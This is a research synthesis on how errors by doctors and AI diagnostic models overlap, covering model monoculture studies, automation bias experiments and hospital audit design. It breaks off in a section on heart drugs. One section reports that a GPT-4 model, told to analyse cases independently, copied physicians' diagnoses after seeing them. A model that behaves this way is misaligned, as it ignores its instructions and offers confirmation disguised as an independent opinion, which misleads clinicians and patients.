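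| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 845 | 80 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 15 |

Researchers use three main measures of overlap:

- The double-fault rate is the share of cases on which both readers are wrong, here 1.5%. It needs a comparison, because two poor readers will often be wrong together by chance. The doctor errs on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%, so independent errors would coincide on 0.71% (9.5% × 7.5%). The observed rate is 2.1 times that.
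- The error correlation, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as before, is about 0.10 in this table.
- Agreement when both are wrong counts only the 15 shared errors, and gives the share in which the doctor and the model chose the same wrong diagnosis. The table doesn't contain this information.

The same table can be described as showing "twice as many shared errors as expected" or "a correlation of 0.10", though the first sounds much worse. For someone seeking a second opinion, the most useful figure is probably that the model is also wrong on 15 of the 95 cases the doctor gets wrong, and right on the other 80. Errors are harder to notice when both give the same wrong diagnosis, because their agreement is reassuring, whereas two different diagnoses would show that something needs checking.

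Readers with nothing in common can also err on the same cases. Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, assuming the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) ran 27 such versions through a million tests each and found that they failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained that this should happen because some inputs are harder than others.

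The effect can be large. Suppose two doctors each misdiagnose 2% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, a tenth of cases are hard, and the doctors' errors are independent within each group. Each doctor is wrong on 6.8% of all cases. Both are wrong on 2.5%, and nearly all of those are hard cases. That is more than five times the 0.46% you would get by multiplying their overall error rates.

### Comparing hundreds of models

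Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. A second leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, had 349 models and mostly ten answer choices per question. The figure there was 42%, against 13% by chance, and every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict.

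They estimated that on the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same maker raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and having the same basic architecture raised it by about 8. On the first leaderboard, having the same maker added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both missed, while two that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so on about 74%.

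These figures don't necessarily show that better models share more flaws. The chance rates are calculated as if models pick at random among the wrong answers, but exam writers make some wrong answers more plausible than others. If weak models choose any of the wrong answers while strong models choose only the most plausible, two strong models would often make the same mistake even if they had learned from entirely different material. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and ignores differences in difficulty.

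### Separating shared flaws from hard questions

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the two leaderboards to test how much question difficulty matters. (Garg had also worked on the original study.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then uses both to predict how likely each model is to answer each question correctly. The excess correlation is any tendency of two models to succeed and fail together beyond what these predictions account for.

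Adjusting for question difficulty substantially reduced most of the excess in shared errors. For some pairs of models, the excess went from strongly positive to slightly negative, meaning they shared slightly fewer errors than difficulty would predict.

This method can hide a flaw that the models share, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model misses a question because they all learned from the same faulty source, the method classifies the question as hard and the shared flaw doesn't appear in the results. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training. When the researchers analyzed only these models, the models appeared almost unrelated. The correlation emerged only as the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer the questions that OpenAI's models missed.

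So overlap in errors is hardest to detect where it is most complete. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of shared errors. They recommend that researchers justify their choice of baseline, models and questions in advance, then check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices.

Jo and colleagues concluded that the data from the first leaderboard can't show whether there is a monoculture. In the Hugging Face results, however, the models fell into two clusters. These seemed to follow who had built the models and what they had built them from, and did not correspond to different skills, such as mathematics or reading. The researchers take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

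The right baseline depends on the question. A hospital that wants to know how many cancers both readers miss should use the plain double-fault rate, because a missed cancer harms the patient even if the scan was hard to read. A hospital deciding whether to buy a second AI product also needs to know why both readers missed the same cancers, because a different product may fix a shared flaw but probably won't make a hard scan easier to read.

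In medicine, researchers can distinguish a flaw the models share from a case that is simply hard, because they can estimate a case's difficulty from how doctors do without AI. The leaderboards lack this comparison. If nine in ten unaided doctors diagnose a case correctly and every model misses it, the models share a flaw. If most of the doctors miss it too, the case may just be hard, or the models may have learned the doctors' mistake.

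### What a second vendor adds

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the difference between asking one model twice and asking two models. They wanted to know whether language models could usefully trade in a prediction market, where traders bet on the right answer and the price reflects their combined view. They tested four small models from different makers on questions with two possible answers.

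The errors of two runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for two different models. Ten runs of one model therefore carry about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models would carry about as much as 2.2.

A doctor checking one answer is more interested in what a single extra query would catch. Suppose each model is wrong on 30% of questions, roughly the rate of one of the models in the study. At these correlations:

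| Second opinion from | Share of the first model's errors it repeats | Share it catches |
|---|---|---|
| The same model again | 78% | 22% |
| A different maker's model | 58% | 42% |
| A model with independent errors | 30% | 70% |

Switching to another maker's model nearly doubles the share of errors caught, but the share is still well below what it would be if the models' errors were independent. The figures for medicine may be better, because these questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, where models that learned from human writing are probably most likely to make the same mistakes. The models were also far less capable than current ones.

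The title refers to a further finding about preference training, in which a model learns from examples of one response preferred over another. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation between repeated runs of the same model from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. Each model became more consistent with itself, which does not mean it became more like its competitors. The larger model's accuracy also rose from 68% to 78%. Repeating a question to the same well-trained product therefore offers a professional little protection against error.

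Results from diagnosis also suggest that a second vendor helps. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) reports how often a list of five possible diagnoses included the right one. Lists from single models included it in 59.0% of cases on average, compared with 69.1% for combinations of two models, 75.3% for three and 78.0% for four. If the models' misses had been independent, at least one of two models would have listed the right diagnosis in about 83% of cases. Some of the gap between 69.1% and 83% arises because combining two lists into one list of five drops some diagnoses, not because the models miss the same cases.

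Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, ran 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the instructions. The models were similar, but people rarely got an unfavorable result from every model, which partly counters the worry that all models fail the same people. Even rewording the instructions to the same model produced some variety in its results.

This eases the worry that every product might miss the same flaw, but it is less reassuring for a patient, who won't consult 50 models and whose doctors are likely to use two or three of the best. A weak model that makes many random mistakes can get right a case that all the others fail, even though it isn't worth consulting. Accuracy and independence also conflicted in Kim and colleagues' simulated labor market. Employers who used the latest model from each of several companies made more closely correlated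 choices than employers who picked models at random, but they hired better people because the latest models were more accurate.

Querying a model from a different vendor therefore makes errors somewhat more independent, often enough to justify the second query. But it can't remove errors that come from material all the vendors use. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) gives a possible example. Models from four companies answered questions about features of the world's writing systems, and they tended to wrongly credit or deny the same features. The paper traces this shared bias to the texts all the models learned from. Adding a model from a fifth company that trained on the same texts probably wouldn't help.

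### Whether models are growing more alike

If models are converging, the protection a second vendor offers may not last. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, collected answers to open-ended questions from 69 model versions made by 12 companies between March 2023 and July 2026, and could analyze 68 of them. They measured the distance in meaning between answers from different companies' models, where 0 means identical. On a task asking for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On a broader set of real requests, it fell only slightly, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

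By contrast, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that between 2024 and 2026, each model's responses became more similar to each other but less similar to other models' responses, on three representative measures.

Neither study measured errors, and models with similar styles may not make similar errors. Two models that suggest the same ten uses for a brick might still miss different cancers, and two that phrase their answers differently might miss the same one. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) is slightly more relevant. It finds that leading models have become closer in overall performance but still have different strengths and weaknesses. One model could therefore catch another's mistakes, though the finding doesn't tell a hospital which pair of models to choose.

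### Comparing doctors with models

A model's errors might overlap less with a doctor's than with another model's, because doctors also learn from examining patients and seeing what happens to them. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practice diagnosis. They had 40,762 diagnoses from doctors and prompted five language models to list the five most likely diagnoses for each case.

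The models failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual doctor named it in 30% to 38% of the cases a model had missed, most often as the first choice. Groups of five doctors named it in 55% to 65% of those cases. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they were much less likely than two wrong models to rank the same wrong diagnosis first. A doctor is therefore more likely than a second model to disagree with a model that is wrong, and so to expose the error.

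Because of this, adding one doctor's diagnoses improved every model's results, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average doctor. A group of doctors also gained more from adding the best model than from adding another doctor.

However, their errors were not independent. Individual doctors failed to list the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases. The published figures imply that in about 24% of cases, both the most accurate model and a typical doctor missed the diagnosis. That is about 1.4 times the 17% expected if their errors were unrelated, and could happen if some cases are hard for everyone.

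The miss rates are high partly because the platform's editors may choose cases for their educational value, and because doctors could give a single diagnosis while the models had to give five. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were among the best models available in early 2024, but current models miss fewer cases, and the cases they still miss could be ones that doctors miss too.

A small experiment with newer models gives some evidence that models and doctors fail on the same cases. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, gave 40 written cases to four models and 42 orthopedic doctors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 36 right. In 17 cases, most of the senior doctors got the diagnosis wrong, and those 17 included all four that the model missed. If the model's misses had been random, the chance of all four falling among those 17 would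 have been about 3%.

The model was also right in 13 of the 17 cases that most senior doctors missed. A better model can thus catch more of the doctors' errors while giving doctors fewer chances to catch its own. But four misses are far too few to establish how often doctors would catch a newer model's errors. The cases were also text summaries, without the scans and physical examination that orthopedic doctors normally rely on.

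### The evidence from breast screening

In many breast-screening programs, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, so researchers can test whether AI finds cancers that both missed. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied this in 729 Australian women whose cancer was found at a later screening. Experts reviewed each woman's earlier mammogram, which two radiologists had passed as normal, and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and should have been acted on.

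The researchers tested two AI models, and both did worse on cancers that radiologists had missed than on those they had detected. One found 83% of the missed cancers and 90% of the detected ones, and the other found 80% and 87%. Both models also did worse on tumors whose location the experts disagreed about.

The overlap was far from complete, though. The models failed on about 1.6 times as many of the missed cancers as of the detected ones, but they still found roughly four in five of the cancers that two radiologists had overlooked. That is a strong argument for adding a model as an extra reader. (The figures cover only women who had cancer, so they don't show how many false alarms the extra reader would raise.)

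van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, looked at how the errors differ. They selected 26 cancers on which a commercial AI product and human readers had disagreed. The 15 that the AI missed were small, with a median size of 9 mm, while the 11 that human readers missed had a median of 21 mm. It is somewhat surprising that the people missed the larger tumors. Since the researchers left out cancers that both missed, the study can't say how common shared errors are, but it does suggest that people and AI fail for different reasons.

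### How many cases an audit needs

Cases from an online platform or one country's screening program may not resemble those of a particular hospital, so Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to run its own audit. To their knowledge, nobody has yet published a table like theirs comparing unaided doctors with a fixed version of a language model on a hospital's own cases.

Such audits give imprecise estimates because shared errors are rare when both readers are good, so even a large audit finds only a few. In the invented example, the audit found 15 among 1,000 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.9% to 2.5%. The true rate could therefore be about 1.3 to 3.5 times what independence predicts.

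Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if the double-fault rate is more than 1.2 times the expected rate, a limit of 0.86% in the example. The model there fails because the whole interval lies above this limit. To pass, the whole interval would have to lie below it. In an audit of 1,000 cases, that means finding no more than two shared errors, when seven would be expected if the errors were independent. A model whose errors were independent of the doctors' would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases, and only 60% of the time with 20,000.

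An audit of 1,000 cases can therefore reveal a large overlap but can almost never show that the overlap is small. Few hospitals could establish the correct diagnosis for 20,000 cases, and they would have to repeat the work whenever the vendor changed the model. Shared errors are even harder to measure in the most serious cases. If 1% of cases involve a risk of serious harm, a sample of 1,000 includes about ten of them, and the model and doctors may well share no errors on those ten.

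Several hospitals that use the same version of a product could pool their cases. This would hide differences between hospitals but give a usable estimate of how often the product and its typical user fail on the same cases.

The suggested limit also seems too strict. It holds the model to the standard of a perfectly independent reader, which a second doctor wouldn't meet either. In the invented example, the model repeats 16% of the doctor's mistakes. If a second doctor would repeat 30% of them, the hospital would do better with the model as its second reader, even though the model fails the test. A fairer audit would give each case to two doctors and the model, working separately, and compare how much the doctors' mistakes overlap with each other and with the model's.

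Even a large and fair audit measures the errors of people and models that have not seen each other's answers. Once they have, their answers can quickly stop being independent. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial. The model listed all of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it answered first, and in 48% when it answered after seeing the doctor's list.

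## Experiments on professionals who share an AI adviser

Researchers can study how seeing a model's answer affects doctors by showing many of them the same answer and recording who gets which case wrong. In the most direct test, He and colleagues ran two preregistered lung-scan experiments (they fixed their plans in advance) with 576 medical trainees at a teaching hospital in China.

### Trainees reading the same scans with the same AI

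In the first experiment, 336 trainees attended a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, then judged 30 CT scans, half of which showed cancer. The researchers randomly assigned the trainees to four groups of 84. One group had AI help only in the workshop, one only while judging the scans, one both times and one never. The AI outlined the suspicious spot and gave a probability of cancer. If a probability above 50% counts as a diagnosis of cancer, the AI was correct on 25 of the 30 scans.

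He and colleagues measured overlap in two ways. For the shared-error index, they took each scan that a trainee got wrong, counted how many others in the group also got it wrong, and averaged the counts. They also formed every possible panel of three within a group, let the majority decide, and compared the result with what the panel would have achieved if its members' errors were independent. (The panels existed only on the computer, so nobody discussed a case.)

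| When trainees had AI help | One trainee's accuracy | Panel's accuracy | Panel's accuracy with independent errors | Shortfall in points | Shared-error index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 | 47.1 |
| While judging the scans | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 | 25.7 |
| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 | 41.3 |
| Both times | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 | 21.2 |

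Errors overlapped less among trainees who consulted the same AI while judging than among trainees who had no AI, which is evidence against the simple claim that a shared adviser makes people share errors.

The index fell partly because accuracy improved. When everyone makes fewer errors, fewer colleagues are wrong about any given scan. If errors were independent, the index would be about 27 for the group without AI and 20 for the group that had AI while judging. The actual figures are 1.8 and 1.3 times those values, so the overlap shrank by more than better accuracy alone would explain.

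One reason is that the trainees already shared a mistake. Without AI, they wrongly called about 43% of the benign scans malignant. Panels did little better, at 41.5%, because their members misjudged the same scans. Among trainees who had AI only while judging, individuals wrongly called about 20% of the benign scans malignant and panels 13%.

They also missed more cancers with AI. Individual trainees' miss rate rose from about 21% to 29%, and the panels' rose from 17.5% to 21.6%. The improvement in the table's second row therefore comes entirely from fewer false alarms, and a patient with cancer would have been slightly better off with a panel that had no AI. Only the group that had AI both times improved on both kinds of error, and its panels missed 9.1% of cancers.

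The other reason is that the trainees did not defer much. Those who had AI only while judging rejected about two thirds of its wrong answers but also 23% of its right ones. Since the AI was usually right, more than three quarters of their errors came from rejecting good advice. These errors seem to have been fairly scattered among the trainees, so a panel could outvote them.

If everyone had followed the AI on every scan, every trainee and every panel would have been right on 83.3% of the scans, the same as the AI alone, and the shared-error index would have been 83, its maximum. The panels in the last row were more accurate than that, so the experiment is good evidence that people can share an adviser without sharing its errors. It provides little evidence about a profession that defers to the AI, because these trainees did not defer to it.

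It also isn't clear that the trainees could tell good advice from bad, because a trainee who rejects a wrong answer may have spotted the mistake or may just have stuck to a first impression. He and colleagues argue that AI in the workshop made trainees better at deciding when to overrule it. Those trainees rejected fewer correct answers, but they rejected wrong ones no more often (66% against 67%). A difference appears only if any probability of malignancy below 95% counts as a benign verdict, and a trainee who saw 90% on the screen is unlikely to have read that as benign.

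### What trainees carry over when the AI is gone

In the second experiment, 240 other trainees judged 15 scans without AI. Those who had used AI on the previous 15 scans were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had it. Their panels' shortfall was 2.6 points instead of 5.2.

This is good news about learning, but weaker evidence about overlap. The index fell from 31.9 to 18.4, yet in both groups it was nearly twice what independent errors would give. These trainees shared fewer errors mostly because they made fewer. (The error correlation gives a kinder picture. By a rough calculation from the same figures, it fell from 0.23 to 0.12.)

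Using AI only in the workshop raised individual accuracy in both experiments but left panels slightly further from independence, with a shortfall of 6.4 points instead of 5.1 in the first and 5.8 instead of 5.2 in the second. He and colleagues suggest that examples marked up by AI teach everyone to read scans the same way. Trainees who get advice about a scan they are already judging can compare it with their own view, which may keep their ways of reading more varied.

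The differences are small, and the significance tests add little evidence that they are real. The tests compare thousands of simulated panels drawn from the same trainees, so a low p-value mainly reflects the size of the simulation, and another class of trainees might give a different result. If the effect is real, it matters for second opinions, because the trainees in these groups made their errors while working without AI. A hospital that asks a colleague to read a scan without the product may get a less independent opinion than it expects if the colleague learned to read scans from that product.

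### Qualified doctors and wrong advice

Several other experiments show qualified doctors following wrong advice more readily, although none of them measured overlap. The loss of 14 to 18 points mentioned at the start comes from Qazi and colleagues (2026), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In that trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan, whose training had covered how to evaluate a model's output critically, received six written cases and diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they were free to ignore. About 70% consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

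Half the physicians saw the model's unaltered recommendations, and the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The group shown errors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 18.3 points, and 14.0 points on a broader score for diagnostic reasoning.

These averages cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the physicians lost about 37 points on each case where the advice was wrong. But the study had no group without AI, so some of this loss may come from missing good advice rather than from being misled. A doctor who would have got the case wrong anyway would not have scored higher without the wrong suggestion.

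*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included consultations in which doctors had no help from AI. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation. It displayed possible diagnoses in about half of them and ran unseen in the background in the others.

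When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of consultations (29 of 51). Doctors who couldn't see it did so in 40.4% (19 of 47). This difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09), and the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference is about −3 to 37 percentage points.

The 40.4% is probably the more useful number. Those doctors made the model's mistake without any prompting from it, so roughly 40 of every 57 shared errors would have happened anyway. A study without this comparison would put all 57 down to deference. The display also did more good than harm. Across all consultations, doctors' first diagnoses matched a correct suggestion 13 points more often when they could see it and matched a wrong one 5 points more often. (One of the authors' listed affiliations is Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.)

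The clearest signs of deference come from mammography. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten readers judged 60 cases unaided, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked at those images slightly less.

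False alarms did not spread in the same way. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, readers were right 39% of the time with the AI and 21% without it. The mock-jury experiments gave reason to expect that fear of a lawsuit would mostly make doctors repeat an AI's false alarms, but nobody in the reading study could be sued, which may partly explain the difference. It is also easier to examine and dismiss a mark on the screen than to notice that one is missing.

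The second mammography study is relevant to whether doctors should read an examination before seeing the AI's answer. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible.

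When the radiologists saw the altered recommendation first, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they made their own assessment first, they still changed a correct answer to match the AI in 33.9%. Assessing the case first therefore did little to keep the final answer independent. It can still record the radiologist's initial judgment, but the record is useful only if someone consults it.

Heatmaps showing which parts of the image the AI had relied on cut both rates by about half. But the heatmap round always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the images for the third time, so familiarity could explain some of the improvement. The most experienced pair of radiologists followed the altered advice less often than the least experienced pair (30.0% against 41.7% when the AI's advice came first), but there were only two radiologists at each level of experience.

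### From average accuracy to shared errors

None of the studies of qualified doctors reports how often two doctors were wrong about the same case. Even so, showing all the doctors the same wrong suggestion makes their errors correlated, because it raises every doctor's chance of error on that case but not on the others. Hard cases have the same effect, as the previous section explained.

In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists got 82.3% of mammograms right when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

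Suppose two of these readers work separately, and apart from the advice no mammogram is harder than another:

| Suggestion | Share of cases | One reader wrong | Both readers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 17.7% | 3.1% |
| Wrong | 30% | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| All cases | 100% | 28.7% | 11.1% |

If errors were independent, two readers would both be wrong on 8.3% of cases. The double-fault rate is about a third higher, and the error correlation is 0.14. Four fifths of the joint errors fall on the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions. Inexperienced readers did far worse with wrong advice, getting only 19.8% right, and their error correlation is 0.32.

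A product that hospitals would buy should be wrong less often than this. If it were wrong on 5% of cases, the correlation for the experienced readers would be only about 0.04. But a patient whose mammogram got a wrong suggestion would still have a 30% chance of two wrong readings, ten times the chance for anyone else. A hospital that looked only at the correlation could easily miss this risk.

The same arithmetic applies to the 14 cancers in the Nottingham study. If every reader performed like the median one, two unaided readers would both miss about 8% of them, and two readers using the AI would both miss about 37%. That is a large loss of protection, but it concerns only cancers the AI misses. A full comparison would also count the cancers the AI helps readers find.

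### Seeing the evidence and keeping the belief

A profession might recover from shared errors if doctors noticed that their patients weren't responding as the AI predicted. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 self-reported physicians from an online survey platform. Each treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and then immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

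The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. At those rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labeled highly sensitive would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others.

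At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the patients the AI had favored and 51 for the others. Although their average rating for the second group was about right, they had withheld a useful drug from nearly half of those patients.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and they rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, though the correct rating was zero. They seem to have credited the drug because most patients recovered after taking it.

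The physicians had good reason to trust the label at first, since the disease was invented and they had no other information. It is more worrying that they didn't change their minds after 60 immediate results. In practice, doctors often wait months to learn how a patient did, and may never find out, although they also know much more about the patient. These experiments didn't include a group with a label from a human colleague or a group with no label, so they can't show whether AI labels are especially hard to unlearn. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable were no more influenced by it.

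Vinas and colleagues tested only whether each physician could learn alone. The 105 physicians in the first experiment made 6,300 treatment decisions in total, and anyone who pooled the results would have quickly seen that the labels were uninformative. If individual doctors are this bad at noticing a flaw, finding it depends on someone who can see everyone's results, such as the vendor or a large hospital group.

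### Doctors who give the AI too little weight

Not every study finds deference. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomized study of 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but its help did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its answers too little weight. Patients missed out on more accurate readings, but giving the AI little weight also limits how far its errors spread.

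*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes on real consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They take this as strong evidence that the physicians were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote.

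That conclusion seems right for wholesale copying, but it is less reassuring about occasional errors. If physicians accepted one wrong diagnosis in a hundred, the two sets of notes would still look almost identical.

The results may conflict less than they seem to. The radiologists in Pesapane's study resisted wrong advice about two thirds of the time, and the Chinese trainees rejected plenty of good advice. People apparently aren't very good at telling good AI advice from bad, so how much error they share depends on how often they follow the AI, which varies a great deal between settings.

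### When the model copies the doctor

Professionals can also influence the AI's answer. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians a customized version of GPT-4 to work with on written cases. In one arm, the model gave its opinion first. In the other, the physician worked out an answer, then pasted it in with the case for a second opinion.

The researchers had instructed the model to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's. When the transcripts suggested that it wasn't doing this, the researchers checked a sample. In that sample, the model reproduced every diagnosis on the physician's list in 48% of cases when it had seen the list, but in only 3% when it hadn't.

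A second opinion from a model that echoes the physician is worth much less than it appears to be, because the model would often confirm a wrong diagnosis. But this echoing does not make doctors across the profession more alike, since it reinforces their separate errors instead of imposing one of the model's own.

The physicians still benefited, scoring 75% with conventional resources, 82% after the model's second opinion and 85% when the model went first. The gap between the last two could be due to chance, but on final diagnoses and next steps alone, physicians did 8.9 points better when the model went first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). A hospital that looked only at scores would therefore probably let the model go first, which protects the doctor's own judgment least.

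An instruction in the prompt was evidently not enough to stop this model from copying the doctor's answer. Software could solve the problem by withholding that answer until the model has given its own.

### Two separate answers and a tiebreaker

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

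The result is the same as a majority vote among the AI and two unaided readers, the best panel in the section on the mathematics, but the second reader is needed only when the AI and the first reader disagree. At that section's error rates (10% for each reader and 5% for the AI), they would disagree in 14% of cases.

Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice by recombining more than 41,000 judgments from ten existing datasets. Four of the datasets were medical, and the rest covered tasks such as spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The procedure was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. However, it adds considerable work, because it needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

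Using a tiebreaker worked better than showing people the AI's advice because people are reluctant to change their minds. When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, people who saw its advice switched only 34% of the time, while a tiebreaker who hadn't seen the AI's answer agreed with it 71% of the time.

When the AI was wrong, however, the procedure did 11.89 points worse than ordinary advice. The procedure overturns a wrong AI answer only if two people in a row get the case right. Cases that an AI gets wrong also tend to be hard for people, and tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. People who had reached the right answer before receiving wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time.

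The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. If the margins stayed the same, the procedure would improve average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. This result is much less conclusive about a flaw in a shared product, because the flaw consists of exactly those cases on which the procedure did worse.

How well the tiebreaker procedure would perform on such a flaw depends on how good doctors are without the AI and how far they would otherwise defer to it. In the twenty-presentations example, unaided doctors caught nine in ten of the patients the model missed, so the procedure would catch 81% of them. Doctors who always followed the model would catch none. Doctors who gave up a right answer a fifth of the time, as people in these datasets did, would catch about 72%. The procedure does better than either here, unlike in the datasets, because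 doctors rarely miss this presentation on their own. It is therefore a good safeguard if the profession defers heavily to the model, but it adds much less if doctors already tend to trust their own judgment.

Amoei and colleagues recommend the same rule for hospitals, with disagreements going to an independent second clinician. Neither version checks the cases where the first doctor and the model agree, which include every error they share. Sending a random sample of the agreed cases to another reader would catch a few of these errors and, more usefully, show how common they are.

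### What the experiments leave out

The only experiments that measured shared errors among people with the same adviser used beginners, whose main training was a lecture and a short workshop. Experienced radiologists probably share fewer crude biases, such as overdiagnosing cancer, so an AI would have less to correct, and shared errors might fall less or not at all. The studies of qualified doctors can't settle this because they report averages, which don't show whether doctors made the same errors.

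The experiments were also short, and wrong advice was far more common than it should be in practice. The AI was wrong on 17% of the Chinese trainees' scans, on 28 of the 60 cases in the Nottingham study and on half the cases in one arm of the Pakistani trial. People who see that many errors in one sitting may become wary. A doctor who has used a product for two years and rarely noticed a mistake might check less, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

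The lung-scan AI gave a probability next to an image that the trainee still had to interpret, whereas a chatbot supplies a finished written answer. He et al. caution that their results may not extend to tools whose output people can copy. There is no comparable experiment on doctors who use chatbots in their daily work.

The participants also had no lawsuit to fear. The Chinese trainees competed for small cash prizes for accuracy, which gave them a good reason to think for themselves, whereas a doctor who overrides the AI might have to explain that decision to a jury. An experiment could add some of this pressure by telling participants that a panel of lay people would review their decisions and assign blame.

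Data from existing experiments could fill part of the gap. The double-fault rate can be calculated whenever several doctors judged the same case with the same advice. Cusacovich and colleagues have published their full dataset, in which an average of six or seven doctors judged each case, some with the AI's suggestions and some without. The dataset is too small to give a precise estimate, but pooling data from several such trials might give one.

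## Cases in which one flawed tool misled many professionals

The experiments on shared advisers were short, and the researchers already knew the right answers. Real failures have gone unnoticed for years, so they can show how members of a profession come to make the same mistake and what makes them stop. One of the deadliest involved no software, which makes it a useful baseline for the others.

### Heart drugs prescribed by custom

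Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those with a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, American doctors commonly prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. Heart tracings showed fewer extra beats in patients who took the drugs, which seemed to mean that these patients would live longer.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that last step. Researchers randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after checking that the drug suppressed their extra beats. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate among these patients. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on either drug died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo (3.5%).

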